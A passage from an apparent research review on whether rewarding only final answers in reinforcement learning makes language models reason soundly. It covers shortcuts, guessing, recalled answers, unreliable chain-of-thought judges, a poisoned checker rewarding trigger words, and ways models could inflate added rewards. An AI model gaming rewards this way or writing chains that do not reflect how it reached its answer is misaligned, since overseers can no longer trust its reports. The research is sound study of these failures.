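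Another problem asks how many of the numbers from 1 to 2,024 let the second player win a certain game. The answer is 809, or about two fifths of them. The candidates include 1,012, 675, 506 and 404, which are about a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth of 2,024. They also include 807, 808 and 810. Such near misses are more likely if the model was estimating a simple fraction than if it remembered the answer.

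On the third argument, rates from 33% to 73% are not very similar. A large space of possible answers also does little to prevent guessing if the right one is simple. In the paper's main example, a problem asks for all pairs of functions f and g that satisfy an equation. The model tried f(n) = n with g(n) = n, then f(n) = n + 1 with g(n) = n, and then f(n) = n with g(n) = 1, which is the right answer. Mang and colleagues label the third attempt a miracle step. The model may have recalled the answer from a known problem, but it may also have tried the next simple pair.

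The difference between 83% and 63% doesn't establish that miracle steps come from memory either. When its reasoning has failed, a model can reach the right answer only in some other way, so miracle steps should be more common on problems whose answers are easy to recall or guess. If the 83% comes from the 21 hand-labeled cases, its 95% confidence interval is also wide, from about 60% to 94%. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that the link to memory is only a correlation.

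Changing the numbers in the problems would directly test whether the model recalls answers or guesses them. A recalled answer would stay the same and become wrong, while an informed guess would change with the numbers. Running the probe on problems from contests held after the model's release would also prevent most recall.

### False positives in stronger models

Mang and colleagues then tested four leading models of 2025 on 32 questions, with one response per question. Human annotators examined the solutions:

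| Model | Right answers | False positives among them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 (14%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26 | 11 (42%) |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 (48%) |

The researchers chose questions that their small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with a sound chain of reasoning. Such questions are prone to shortcuts, so the rates don't apply to mathematics in general. The annotators also found o4-mini's solutions hard to judge because they were so short, and OpenAI doesn't show its models' full chains.

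One problem is to find how many pairs of positive numbers satisfy (1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab. Claude found one pair by trial, failed to find others, and answered that there was only one. This answer is correct, but it needs a proof. The sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product, so the three factors are at least 2√(2a), 4√b and 2√(2ab). The product of these bounds is 32ab, so each factor must equal its bound, which happens only when a = 1/2 and b = 1.

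In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined newer models on a broader set of questions. They collected 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A panel of up to three language models judged whether each solution used a shortcut, such as guessing or a numerical search, instead of the reasoning the question was meant to test.

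The panel found shortcuts in 8.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's right answers, 21.0% of GPT-5.5's and 23.7% of Claude Opus 4.8's. The highest rate was 44.1%, for GPT-4.1, which the researchers included as a deliberately weaker model. Gemini's low rate may partly reflect the voting rule. Models on the panel couldn't judge their own solutions, so a Gemini solution counted as a shortcut only if both other judges agreed, while two votes out of three were enough for models outside the panel.

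Shortcuts became more common as questions got harder. Counting right and wrong answers together, the rate was 2.2% on easy textbook problems, 28.3% on contest problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. Answer format also seemed to matter. The rate was 16% on PHYBench, a hard physics test whose answers are formulas, and 42% on the mathematics part of Humanity's Last Exam. Ren and colleagues suggest that integers are easier to search for than formulas, but don't claim to have shown the cause.

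A shortcut, as Ren and colleagues use the term, isn't always a false positive. In one of their examples, a model must find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It takes the sixth root, about 200,162, tests the nearby odd numbers for primality and multiplies the primes until the product matches. They count this as a shortcut because it avoids the intended number theory. But a number has only one prime factorization, so a matching product proves the answer. If the model calculated correctly, its reasoning is sound.

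They also call their rates lower bounds, because the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that human experts had found. But it flagged 17% of the solutions that the experts considered clean. If these error rates held everywhere, the panel would understate the true rate only where that rate is above about 30%, and would overstate it below that. False alarms are much rarer on easy problems, given the 2.2% rate there, but the rates for the models' right answers could be too high or too low.

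Ren and colleagues then told three of the strongest models not to use shortcuts and allowed them to say they couldn't solve a problem rigorously. With the strictest instructions, overall accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined to answer 22.5% of the questions. The share of questions with a right answer and no shortcut fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. So most of the lost accuracy had come from shortcuts, although the models also gave up on some problems they could have solved properly.

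### Rewarding solutions with a rubric

Instructions can discourage shortcuts in a finished model, but Mang and colleagues tried to stop training from rewarding them. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a 10-point rubric for each training problem, with points for specific actions such as checking a condition or linking one step to the next. A smaller model learned to grade solutions with these rubrics, and its score, divided by 10, replaced the outcome reward in training Qwen3-4B-Base.

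The grader missed some false positives. They made up 98.2% of the right answers it gave 0 points, but also 17.6% of those it gave all 10 points.

The researchers evaluated the result using verified pass@k, a metric similar to Wen and colleagues' CoT-Pass@K, with Gemini judging the chains of thought. On AIME 2024, the model trained with an outcome reward reached a verified pass@1024 of 26.7%, while the model trained with rubrics reached 62.6%.

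The gap between ordinary and verified scores narrowed from 31.2 to 21.3 points, which implies ordinary pass@1024 scores of about 58% and 84%. The outcome-trained model's 58% is below the 64% that a random-number generator would reach in 1,024 attempts.

The gain may have come from something other than grading the reasoning. The rubrics gave partial credit, which can make learning easier by itself, as Clay and colleagues found with their milestones. The rubrics also brought in knowledge from Gemini, a much stronger model. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the rubrics from the effect of Gemini, because having it grade every step directly would have cost too much.

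Gemini also judged the final results, so the researchers compared its verdicts with those of human annotators. Gemini and the annotators agreed 88% of the time, with no clear bias towards either model. Gemini caught 97% of the false positives the annotators had found, but the annotators judged about a quarter of the chains it rejected to be sound.

A judge's rare errors also matter more when a model makes many attempts at a question. Gemini accepted about 3% of the chains that people considered unsound. If a model reaches the right answer 20 times, always by unsound reasoning, and Gemini's errors are independent, Gemini would accept at least one of those chains about 45% of the time. Gemini made most of these errors on the outcome-trained model's responses, so they probably made the rubrics' advantage look smaller than it was.

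The improvement looks smaller by the human labels than by verified pass@1024. Annotators labeled 152 of the outcome-trained model's 403 right answers (38%) as false positives, compared with 153 of 457 (33%) for the rubric-trained model.

The kinds of error changed more than this small drop suggests. In the larger set that Gemini judged, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 and neglected preconditions from 232 to 113, but errors that didn't affect the result rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute this rise to longer and more detailed solutions, which leave more room for mistakes. On the problem about the reflected point, for example, the rubric-trained model correctly proved that two rounds cancel out, then made a harmless arithmetic mistake while checking its answer.

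## Why rewarding answers might favour sound reasoning

An outcome reward reinforces a lucky guess as much as a careful derivation of the same answer. Wen and colleagues argue, using a short piece of algebra about GRPO, that training can still improve the reasoning, because a sound chain ends in the right answer more often than an unsound one. Over many samples, sound chains would then make up a larger share of the rewarded responses than of all responses.

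### The theorem and its proof

For a single question, let p be the share of the model's responses that have a sound chain. Let α be the chance that a sound chain ends in the right answer, and β the chance that an unsound one does. Wen and colleagues assume that α is greater than β, and call this the Logic Prior because they expect pre-training to have given the model enough knowledge and logic to make it true. They also assume that the group contains both right and wrong answers and is large enough for its mean and standard deviation to be close to their expected values.

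1. The expected reward is α for a sound chain and β for an unsound one, so the group's mean is μ = pα + (1 − p)β.
2. The expected advantage of a sound chain is (α − μ)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation. Substituting μ turns this into (1 − p)(α − β)/σ.
3. The expected advantage of an unsound chain is (β − μ)/σ, which becomes −p(α − β)/σ.
4. Since α is greater than β, sound chains have a positive expected advantage and unsound chains a negative one. GRPO makes responses with positive advantages more likely, so p should rise with every update.

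Because the reward is always 0 or 1, σ is √(μ(1 − μ)). Suppose that 20% of chains are sound, that sound chains reach the right answer 90% of the time, and that unsound ones do so 30% of the time. The mean reward μ is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42, and the standard deviation σ is 0.494. The expected advantage is 0.48/0.494, or +0.97, for a sound chain and −0.12/0.494, or −0.24, for an unsound one. The average update therefore favours sound chains, even though more than half of the right answers come from unsound ones.

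| p | α | β | Group mean | Sound chains | Unsound chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.42 | +0.97 | −0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.78 | +0.29 | −1.16 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.20 | +2.00 | −0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.68 | −0.17 | +0.04 |

The third row is the ideal case, in which the answer always shows whether the reasoning was sound. In the last row, α is smaller than β and the signs reverse, so training would make sound reasoning rarer.

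The signs of the advantages do not depend on the group being large. The advantages in any GRPO group sum to zero, so a chain's expected advantage is proportional to its success rate minus μ, whatever the group's size. With groups of eight, the advantages in the first row would be +0.90 and −0.22.

The fourth step is less secure than the algebra before it. A positive average advantage doesn't guarantee that p rises, because the gradient also depends on how the probability is divided among individual responses. Suppose the model in the first example stores a separate weight for every possible response. Suppose also that the sound chains come in thousands of different wordings, while every right answer after an unsound chain is the same short response, which has a probability of 24%. One gradient update of size 1 would raise the probability of the short response to about 30% and lower that of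 the sound chains from 20% to about 18.5%, despite their average advantage of +0.97. A neural network shares its weights between similar texts, so different wordings of one argument tend to become more likely together. This makes the theorem's conclusion plausible, but the proof doesn't cover this effect.

### What could make α smaller than β

After a sound chain of reasoning, the model only has to copy the result into the final line, so α should be close to 1 and the assumption looks easy to satisfy.

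But the reward depends on what the checking program accepts. A sound response receives no reward if it reaches the length limit before the final line, or if it gives 1/2 where a crude program accepts only 0.5. *Checking the Checkers* reports that rule-based programs recognized on average 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics, but only 35% to 58% on general science questions. On those science questions, a guess that happens to match the expected form could receive more reward than a derivation that ends in an equivalent expression.

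Checking the answer is therefore an imperfect test of the chain. It wrongly rejects a share 1 − α of sound chains and wrongly accepts a share β of unsound ones. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes GRPO with any grader that makes such errors. The difference between the expected advantages of good and bad responses is J/σ, where J is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. For an answer check, J is α − β, which also appears in the theorem.

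This analysis predicts that as long as J is positive, errors only slow learning. At J = 0 the reward contains no information, and below 0 training makes the model worse. *Checking the Checkers* describes coding experiments with randomly flipped rewards that followed this pattern. At the same J, however, accepting bad programs did more damage than rejecting good ones.

*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) notes that in several models that represent verifier errors as random flips, each error is independent of the others. Unsound reasoning is different because a language model can learn a faulty method that keeps producing right answers, whereas it can't learn to trigger an independent error.

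### Shortcuts that beat the group's average

Wen and colleagues put all unsound chains into one class. Their formula also works for a finer division, though the result that follows is a derivation from it and not one of their findings. If chains of kind j make up a share pⱼ of the responses and end in the right answer with probability hⱼ, then

μ = Σ pⱼhⱼ and expected advantage of kind j = (hⱼ − μ)/σ

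Any kind of chain that succeeds more often than the group's average therefore has a positive expected advantage, whether or not it is sound. The next table divides the unsound chains of the first example into three invented kinds, keeping their average success rate at 30%.

| Kind of chain | Share of responses | Chance of the right answer | Expected advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound derivation | 20% | 0.90 | +0.97 |
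| Recalled answer after a sham derivation | 10% | 1.00 | +1.18 |
| Informed guess | 20% | 0.50 | +0.16 |
| Faulty derivation | 50% | 0.08 | −0.69 |

The theorem still holds here, since the average advantage of all unsound chains is −0.24. But nearly all the penalty falls on the faulty derivations. The recalled answers, which resemble some of the miracle steps that Mang and colleagues collected, get a larger advantage than the sound derivations. Informed guesses gain at first but lose once the mean passes 0.5. Recall keeps a positive advantage as long as anything else in the group fails.

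An experiment by Egashira and colleagues, summarized in *Checking the Checkers*, fits this rule. They trained models on arithmetic with a checker that also rewarded wrong answers if the response contained a trigger. When the trigger was the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When it was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy leveled off at 64.3%. A trigger that was rewarded only half the time caused no such drop, as expected if real attempts at the problem succeed more often than that. The drop in accuracy depended on the trigger's average advantage multiplied by how often the model initially used it.

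The same mechanism can spread a style of writing that nobody meant to reward. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) examined why training on answers alone moved a model towards its "thinking" mode. In groups of five responses, a correct response got the largest advantage when it was the only correct one. These responses scored 57.8% on the paper's measure of resemblance to the thinking mode, compared with 40.5% for correct responses in groups with four correct answers. The style was more common among correct responses to harder questions, so it earned larger advantages.

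Wen and colleagues accept that their assumption can fail, because training could reinforce any false beliefs and biases in the base model that sometimes lead to right answers. They suspect that this caused R1-Zero's poor readability and its switching between languages. But the switching needs a different explanation, because a chain in two languages can be sound. If such chains succeeded slightly more often than the rest, GRPO would favor them even without any false belief. That would also fit the slight loss of performance that DeepSeek accepted when it rewarded keeping to one language.

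### Where training on one question would end

The theorem gives the direction of an update but not where training stops. A penalty for drifting away from the base model makes the end point easier to calculate. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the responses y that the trained model writes, where π is the trained model's probability and π₀ the base model's. With a penalty of weight λ, training aims to maximize

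Σ π(y)r(y) − λ Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

where r(y) is the reward. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof of the solution:

1. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the model can raise one only by lowering others. At the maximum, no such exchange helps, which means that r(y) − λ log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − λ has the same value for every response.
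2. Solving for the logarithm gives log π(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y)/λ + a constant.
3. Taking exponentials gives π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ).

With an outcome reward, the optimum multiplies the probability of every right response by exp(1/λ) and of every wrong one by 1, and then rescales them all to add up to 1. Two right responses keep the ratio they had in the base model, even if one has a sound chain and the other doesn't. Applied to the example with p = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, the formula gives these results:

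| | Base model | Optimum at λ = 0.5 | Optimum at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 42% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| Sound chains among all responses | 20% | 37% | 43% |
| Sound chains among right answers | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| Right answers after unsound chains (β) | 30% | 76% | over 99.9% |

This calculation, which Wen and colleagues don't make, qualifies their account. They expect β to fall during training as the model loses its false associations, which would widen the gap between α and β and speed up the improvement. But when a question is considered alone, β rises towards 1 as the model approaches the optimum, because the reward also strengthens right answers that follow unsound chains. The gap closes, and the share of sound chains stops rising at 43%. Sound chains become more common only because the wrong answers, which mostly followed unsound chains, disappear.

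Such training would not improve the reasoning behind the right answers. The recalled answers in the earlier table would rise from 10% to 24% of all responses, but their share of the right answers would stay at 24%.

In practice, training can end somewhere other than the optimum. The penalty also does little to stop a model from losing whole methods, as *ARMOR* (2026) explains. It punishes responses that are unlikely under the base model, but not the absence of responses that the base model would have written, so a model can settle on a few shortcuts with little penalty. In the example with λ = 0.01, the penalty is 0.009 at the optimum and would be 0.023 for a model that gave only recalled answers. Only 1.4 more right answers per hundred would offset the difference of 0.014.

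Training without a penalty makes such a collapse more likely. In a simplified model of training, Cheng and colleagues find that without a penalty, only the valid strategies with the highest initial probability remain at the end. A sound method that starts ahead could therefore take over completely, but so could a shortcut that starts ahead.

A model may also be unable to represent the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained very simple models that choose each token based only on the previous one, starting from eight random base models whose outputs were valid 25% to 42% of the time. Validity approached 100%, but output variety collapsed and the models moved away from the ideal distribution. Models of the same kind could have come much closer to it.

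### Learning from other questions

A sound chain and an unsound one earn the same reward when both reach the right answer to a question, so the share of sound chains among right answers can rise reliably only if something else separates the two. Rewards on other questions can do this, because a sound method for counting integer pairs still works with new numbers, while a remembered answer or a pair of canceling errors usually doesn't.

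Cheng and colleagues prove a formula for how this could happen. In their simplified model, a network first selects a strategy z for a question and then carries it out. If training changes the chance of selecting z on the questions xᵢ, the chance on a new question x′ becomes

π(z | x′) ∝ π₀(z | x′) × Π [π(z | xᵢ)/π₀(z | xᵢ)]^cᵢ

where Π means that the terms for all training questions are multiplied together, and cᵢ measures how much the network's internal features for the new question overlap with those for question i.

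Suppose four training questions each overlap with the new one by 0.5. On one of them, a shortcut works as well as the sound method, so training doesn't change the ratio of how often the model chooses the sound method to how often it chooses the shortcut. On each of the other three, the shortcut fails and training multiplies this ratio by 4. On the new question, the ratio rises by a factor of 4^(0.5 × 3), or 8. If the model used to choose the shortcut four times as often as the sound method, it now chooses the sound method twice as often as the shortcut. This would happen even if the shortcut also worked on the new question.

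The formula rewards any strategy that succeeds on many problems, even an unsound one. A model that tests a few small cases and then states a general rule may do well across a collection of contest problems, because problem-setters like tidy patterns. The reward would spread this habit as efficiently as it spreads sound reasoning. Cheng and colleagues show that the model loses its ability to solve a new question if none of the strategies favoured in training works on it.

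Whether rewarding answers favours sound reasoning therefore depends partly on the set of questions. Varied questions expose shortcuts that work on only some of them. The formula assumes a fixed library of strategies, fixed features and training questions that don't overlap, so it describes a mechanism but can't predict the size of the effect in a real model.

### Counting only sound solutions

Wen and colleagues tested their view by repeating the pass@k comparison in which Yue and colleagues had seen base models overtake trained ones. Their metric, CoT-Pass@K, uses the same formula as pass@k but counts a response as a success only if its answer is right and a judge accepts its chain of thought. Suppose that 20 of 1,024 responses are right and the judge accepts the reasoning in 2 of those. With K = 64, pass@k is 73% and CoT-Pass@K is 12%.

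The base model was Qwen2.5-32B. DAPO-Qwen-32B is the same model after training on about 17,000 math problems with integer answers using DAPO, an open recipe based on GRPO. The judge was DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a smaller model that specializes in mathematical reasoning. It was instructed to check each solution step by step for calculation errors, faulty logic, misused concepts and missing steps, even if the final answer was right, and to end with a yes or no.

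The judge checked every chain three times. Wen and colleagues reported the results under three voting rules, which required at least one, most, or all of the checks to accept the chain. They also read some of the solutions themselves, concentrating on questions where pass@K was slightly above zero and CoT-Pass@K was zero.

One such question is about a rhombus whose corners lie on the hyperbola x²/20 − y²/24 = 1 and whose diagonals cross at the origin. The task is to find the greatest number that is less than BD² for every such rhombus, where BD is one of the diagonals. The base model wrongly assumed the rhombus was a square, which would make BD² equal to 960. It then gave a corner the wrong coordinates, which halved the result to 480. The right answer is also 480, because BD² is always greater than 480 but can come as close to it as one likes.

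On ordinary pass@K, the base model again caught up with the trained one and in some cases overtook it. But by CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which is too recent for the base model to have memorized.

The advantage was much smaller on two easier tests, MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model also found sound solutions given enough attempts. On Minerva, where the comparison went only up to K = 128, the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch with the training data, since Minerva has many physics problems and free-form answers. They may be right, but then the gain in sound reasoning didn't carry over to a neighboring field.

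Another exception is more relevant to the theorem. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B started from a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and at large K it had no clear lead over that model on either AIME test, even when measured by CoT-Pass@K. Wen and colleagues suggest that the distilled model had already learned most of what an outcome reward could teach it. If so, the wide gap for DAPO-Qwen-32B may depend on starting from a base model that often guesses.

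They used ordinary pass@K for code, where lucky guesses are rare. AceReason-Nemotron-7B beat the distilled model it started from on most versions of LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems. A second trained model, Skywork-OR1-7B, also kept a lead up to K = 1,024 on the one version they tested, but only on medium and hard problems. These results are evidence of wider coverage in programming, but not of sounder reasoning.

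### Soundness during training

To see when the reasoning improves, Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training. The run took more than two weeks on 32 GPUs and reached about 44% on AIME 2024 with one attempt per problem, short of the more than 50% reported for DAPO. For each training question, they calculated the share of right answers whose chains were accepted. According to the single-question calculation, this share shouldn't change.

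The ratio rose from the first training steps, on both easy and hard questions. CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 improved within the first 20 steps, each with 16 gradient updates. The ratio would be expected to rise if sound methods spread from question to question, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. It could also rise if the model collapsed onto its most likely sound chains.

The improvement was slow, however, and incomplete. After 400 steps, the model nearly always answered most of its fully learned questions correctly, but on the median question only about 70% of the right answers had accepted chains. Nearly every group on these questions then contains only right answers and gives no training signal, so the flawed chains go uncorrected. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding answers alone may never remove them.

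The share of flawed chains is similar to the 38% in Mang and colleagues' outcome-trained model, although the models, questions and judges differ.

Wen and colleagues also looked for evidence that doesn't depend on the judge. They took chains written at different stages of training, all for the same questions, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-32B on each collection. If later chains contain better reasoning, models trained on them should do better on new problems. They did, and the copy trained on the final model's chains nearly matched that model's single-attempt accuracy.

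But the later chains were better teaching material whether or not the judge had found errors in them. A chain can be useful to imitate because it explores more options or goes back over its work, even if some of its steps are false. The experiment shows that training on answers produced more useful chains, but not necessarily sound ones.

### Can the judge tell?

The gap on AIME and the rising ratio both depend on an 8-billion-parameter judge. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) audited this judge with the original instructions, three checks per solution and the original voting rules. The audit separately corrupted the reasoning chain and the final answer of solutions.

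Every judge in the audit accepted corrupted chains almost as often as intact ones. The verdicts depended mainly on whether the chain agreed with the final answer, and the original judge accepted most solutions with wrong answers. CoT-Pass@K did distinguish between chains on a Qwen2.5 base model of the kind used in the original study, but on current models it added almost nothing to ordinary pass@K.

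Voting helps only if the three checks make different mistakes. If a judge accepted 10% of unsound chains in each check, and the checks were independent, requiring all three to accept would reduce this to 0.1%, but the rate would stay at 10% if the judge accepted the same unsound chains every time. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which nine leading models, used as judges, provided only about as much information as two independent votes, and three checks by one model probably provide less.

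The manual inspection concentrated on questions for which the judge had rejected every right answer, so it could confirm that the rejections were justified but not reveal how many bad chains the judge had let through.

These failures don't by themselves explain the gap on AIME. If the judge missed errors equally often in both models' chains, it would raise the score more for the model with more unsound right answers, which was probably the base model, and the true gap would be larger than the measured one. The judge's mistakes could create a gap only by favoring the trained model, for example because its flawed chains look tidier or because the judge rejects the base model's clumsy but valid ones. Wen and colleagues mention a related possibility, that the model has learned to write more and more chains in which this particular judge finds no error.

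CoT-Pass@K is best interpreted as a filter that removes blatant guesses, such as the square in the rhombus problem, but misses many single false steps. On that interpretation, training on answers made DAPO-Qwen-32B guess less on hard contest problems. The judge's verdicts can't establish whether each step of the remaining solutions is right.

The theorem remains largely untested because Wen and colleagues didn't measure α and β, though counts like theirs would allow a rough estimate. If sound chains practically always end in the right answer, then practically every wrong answer comes from an unsound chain. In a group of 16 chains with seven right answers, three of them from sound chains, the other 13 chains are unsound and four of those reach the right answer, so β is about 31%. Sorting the unsound chains by method would then show which shortcuts have a success rate above the group's mean,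 and this matters more than their average success rate.

Results are less encouraging on tasks where a program, rather than an unreliable judge, can check the steps. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) applied GRPO to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a reward for answers and format. Accuracy on a hard set of logic problems rose from 46.0% to 91.31%, but reasoning chains with correct answers often contained invalid steps.

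## Tasks on which accuracy rose and reasoning got worse

Invalid steps in a trained model's chains could have been there before training, so finding out whether rewarding answers makes reasoning worse requires measuring the chains before and after. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) did this on 40 kinds of puzzle in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. Training improved accuracy, but on nearly half of them the chains had less effect on the answer or became harder to follow.

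### Two measures of a chain

The first measure is the causal importance of reasoning. Yu and colleagues cut a chain off after each of its tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability of the answer that it gave after the full chain. If this probability is pₖ after k tokens and p_T after all T tokens, then

causal importance = (1/T) Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has two outcomes, this answer or any other. In bits, JS is 0 if the two probabilities of this answer are equal and 1 if one is 0% and the other 100%.

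Suppose the probability is 95% after the full chain. Cutting the chain where the probability is 5% contributes 0.71 to the average, and cutting it where the probability is 90% contributes 0.007. If the probability jumps from 5% to 95% four fifths of the way through the chain, causal importance is 0.57. If the probability is already 90% before the model writes anything and stays there, causal importance is below 0.01.

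Causal importance also depends on where the decisive step comes. If the same jump comes one fifth of the way through and the model spends the rest of the chain checking its work, causal importance is only 0.14. A fairly low value therefore doesn't prove that the chain had no effect on the answer, though a value near zero means that the answer was practically fixed at the start.

The second measure is the sufficiency of reasoning. Yu and colleagues delete the final answer wherever it appears in the chain, then have a second model, GPT-4o-mini, find the answer by following the chain, once with the question and once without it. Sufficiency is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. They call this test permissive because a chain can pass without containing every necessary step. A low score is more informative, since it means the chain is too vague to follow on its own.

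### Forty tasks

The puzzles came from ReasoningGym, a collection of more than 100 tasks whose answers a program can score. Yu and colleagues started with an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters and mostly chose tasks that it solved sometimes but not reliably. They trained it on each task separately, using GRPO with an outcome reward and 20,000 examples.

Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17, so training didn't generally worsen the chains. But causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks, and both measures rose reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains.

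The outcome depended partly on the starting model. Across tasks, the rank correlation between starting and final values was 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency. When the starting model already worked through a task in clear steps, the trained model tended to do so too.

On a geometry task, the trained model calculated slopes, wrote down the equations of two lines and found where they cross. But on a matrix task, where it had to apply a list of operations to a grid of numbers, such as removing a column, replacing every 8 with a 6 or mirroring the grid, its chains of thought only restated the list. They didn't show the grid after any operation, yet the model's accuracy improved. On small sudoku puzzles, it repeated the rules and then gave a solution. Another model, Llama 3.2-3B, was trained on a number puzzle called futoshiki. By the end of training, its chains consisted of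 the words "reasoning process here", copied from the placeholder in its instructions.

These models apparently worked out answers without writing down any useful reasoning. To test this, Yu and colleagues repeated the training with instructions to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the models trained to answer directly were about 5 points more accurate on average than those trained with chains of thought. On tasks where either measure had ended higher, the models trained with chains of thought were 18 points more accurate.

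This result suggests why an outcome reward didn't keep the chains of reasoning from getting worse. If a model can get the answer without a chain of reasoning, the chain can get worse without lowering the reward.

### Correct but unused, used but wrong

A chain can be correct even when the model doesn't use it to reach its answer. In the 17 × 6 example again, every step of the chain 10 × 6 = 60, 7 × 6 = 42, 60 + 42 = 102 is right, but if the model would have answered 102 without the chain, the chain's causal importance is close to zero. A person checking it would learn that the answer is right, but not how the model found it.

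A chain can also be causally important and sufficient when its reasoning is unsound, because neither measure tests soundness. If a chain contains the error 7 × 6 = 48 and the model therefore answers 108, the chain is causally important because the answer depends on it. It is also sufficient, because a second model that follows it faithfully gets 108 with or without the question.

Yu and colleagues give a contrasting example, which they present as a success. They trained a model on the hardest MATH competition problems, and accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. They describe the new reasoning chains as longer, clearer and more detailed.

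One of the problems asks for the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ −|x| + 3. The region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5), and its area is 4.5. The trained model's chain describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), two of which lie outside the region, and calculates its area as ½ × 6 × 1.5 = 4.5. The answer is right by coincidence, so this clearer and more detailed chain is a false positive.

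### Worked solutions and added rewards

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. For the first, they chose eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero, including the matrix task. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a few step-by-step solutions written by OpenAI's o3-mini. They trained it only on the chains, leaving out the final answers. The table shows approximate averages after reinforcement learning:

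| Solutions per task | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | under 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also improved, from about 30% without any solutions to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. Two examples can't teach a model much about a task, so the smallest sets probably worked by getting it to write out intermediate results. On the matrix task, the model began writing out the grid after each operation.

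The second remedy needs no worked solutions. Yu and colleagues added either causal importance or sufficiency to the outcome reward, with equal weight. Rewarding one generally improved the other as well, and accuracy stayed about the same. Since a model could raise its sufficiency by copying the question into the chain, they also used a stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question, and this rose too. (Other process rewards grade the correctness of the steps directly.)

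The added rewards made chains more concrete, but not necessarily more accurate. In one task, the model must find how many swaps make a string of 0s and 1s alternate. A chain from the model trained for causal importance states a method, fills two lists with about 20 numbers each, such as 992, 210 and 689, and gives 557 as the answer. A string of about 20 digits can't need hundreds of swaps. The chain would still earn the added reward if the answer depends on the invented numbers, which it may well do. A model can also raise its causal importance by making its early guesses worse, because the measure counts any difference between the answer before the chain and the answer after it.

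### Chess moves that contradict the analysis

In chess, a program can check the content of a chain as well as its influence. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human player, to check what models wrote about a position.

The researchers first trained two 8-billion-parameter models on 10,000 analyses built from Stockfish's output. Each analysis covers three candidate moves in a fixed format, listing what each move captures, whether it gives check, how the game might continue and how likely the player is to win. The final choice is the move with the highest win rate. The researchers then trained the models with GRPO on chess puzzles, rewarding only the quality of the final move.

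The table compares this training with the paper's own method, verifiable process supervision (VPS). Win-rate error is the average gap between the model's estimates and the engine's. Consistency is the share of positions in which the model chooses the candidate it gave the highest win rate.

| Model and training | Best move found | Win-rate error (points) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, written analyses only | 21.2% | 31.0 | 96.1% |
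| Qwen3-8B, then GRPO on moves | 53.4% | 45.2 | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, then VPS | 53.6% | 21.8 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, written analyses only | 21.5% | 34.6 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, then GRPO on moves | 54.1% | 73.2 | 31.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, then VPS | 54.5% | 28.6 | 98.5% |

GRPO on moves alone made both models about two and a half times as likely to find the best move. But it increased win-rate error by up to 112% and reduced consistency by up to 69%, according to Kim and colleagues. The models also got worse at naming the piece that a move captures. In several examples, Qwen3-8B picked a move that gave check and claimed a forced mate in ten that didn't exist. Checks are often strong moves in puzzles, so choosing them can earn high rewards without real analysis.

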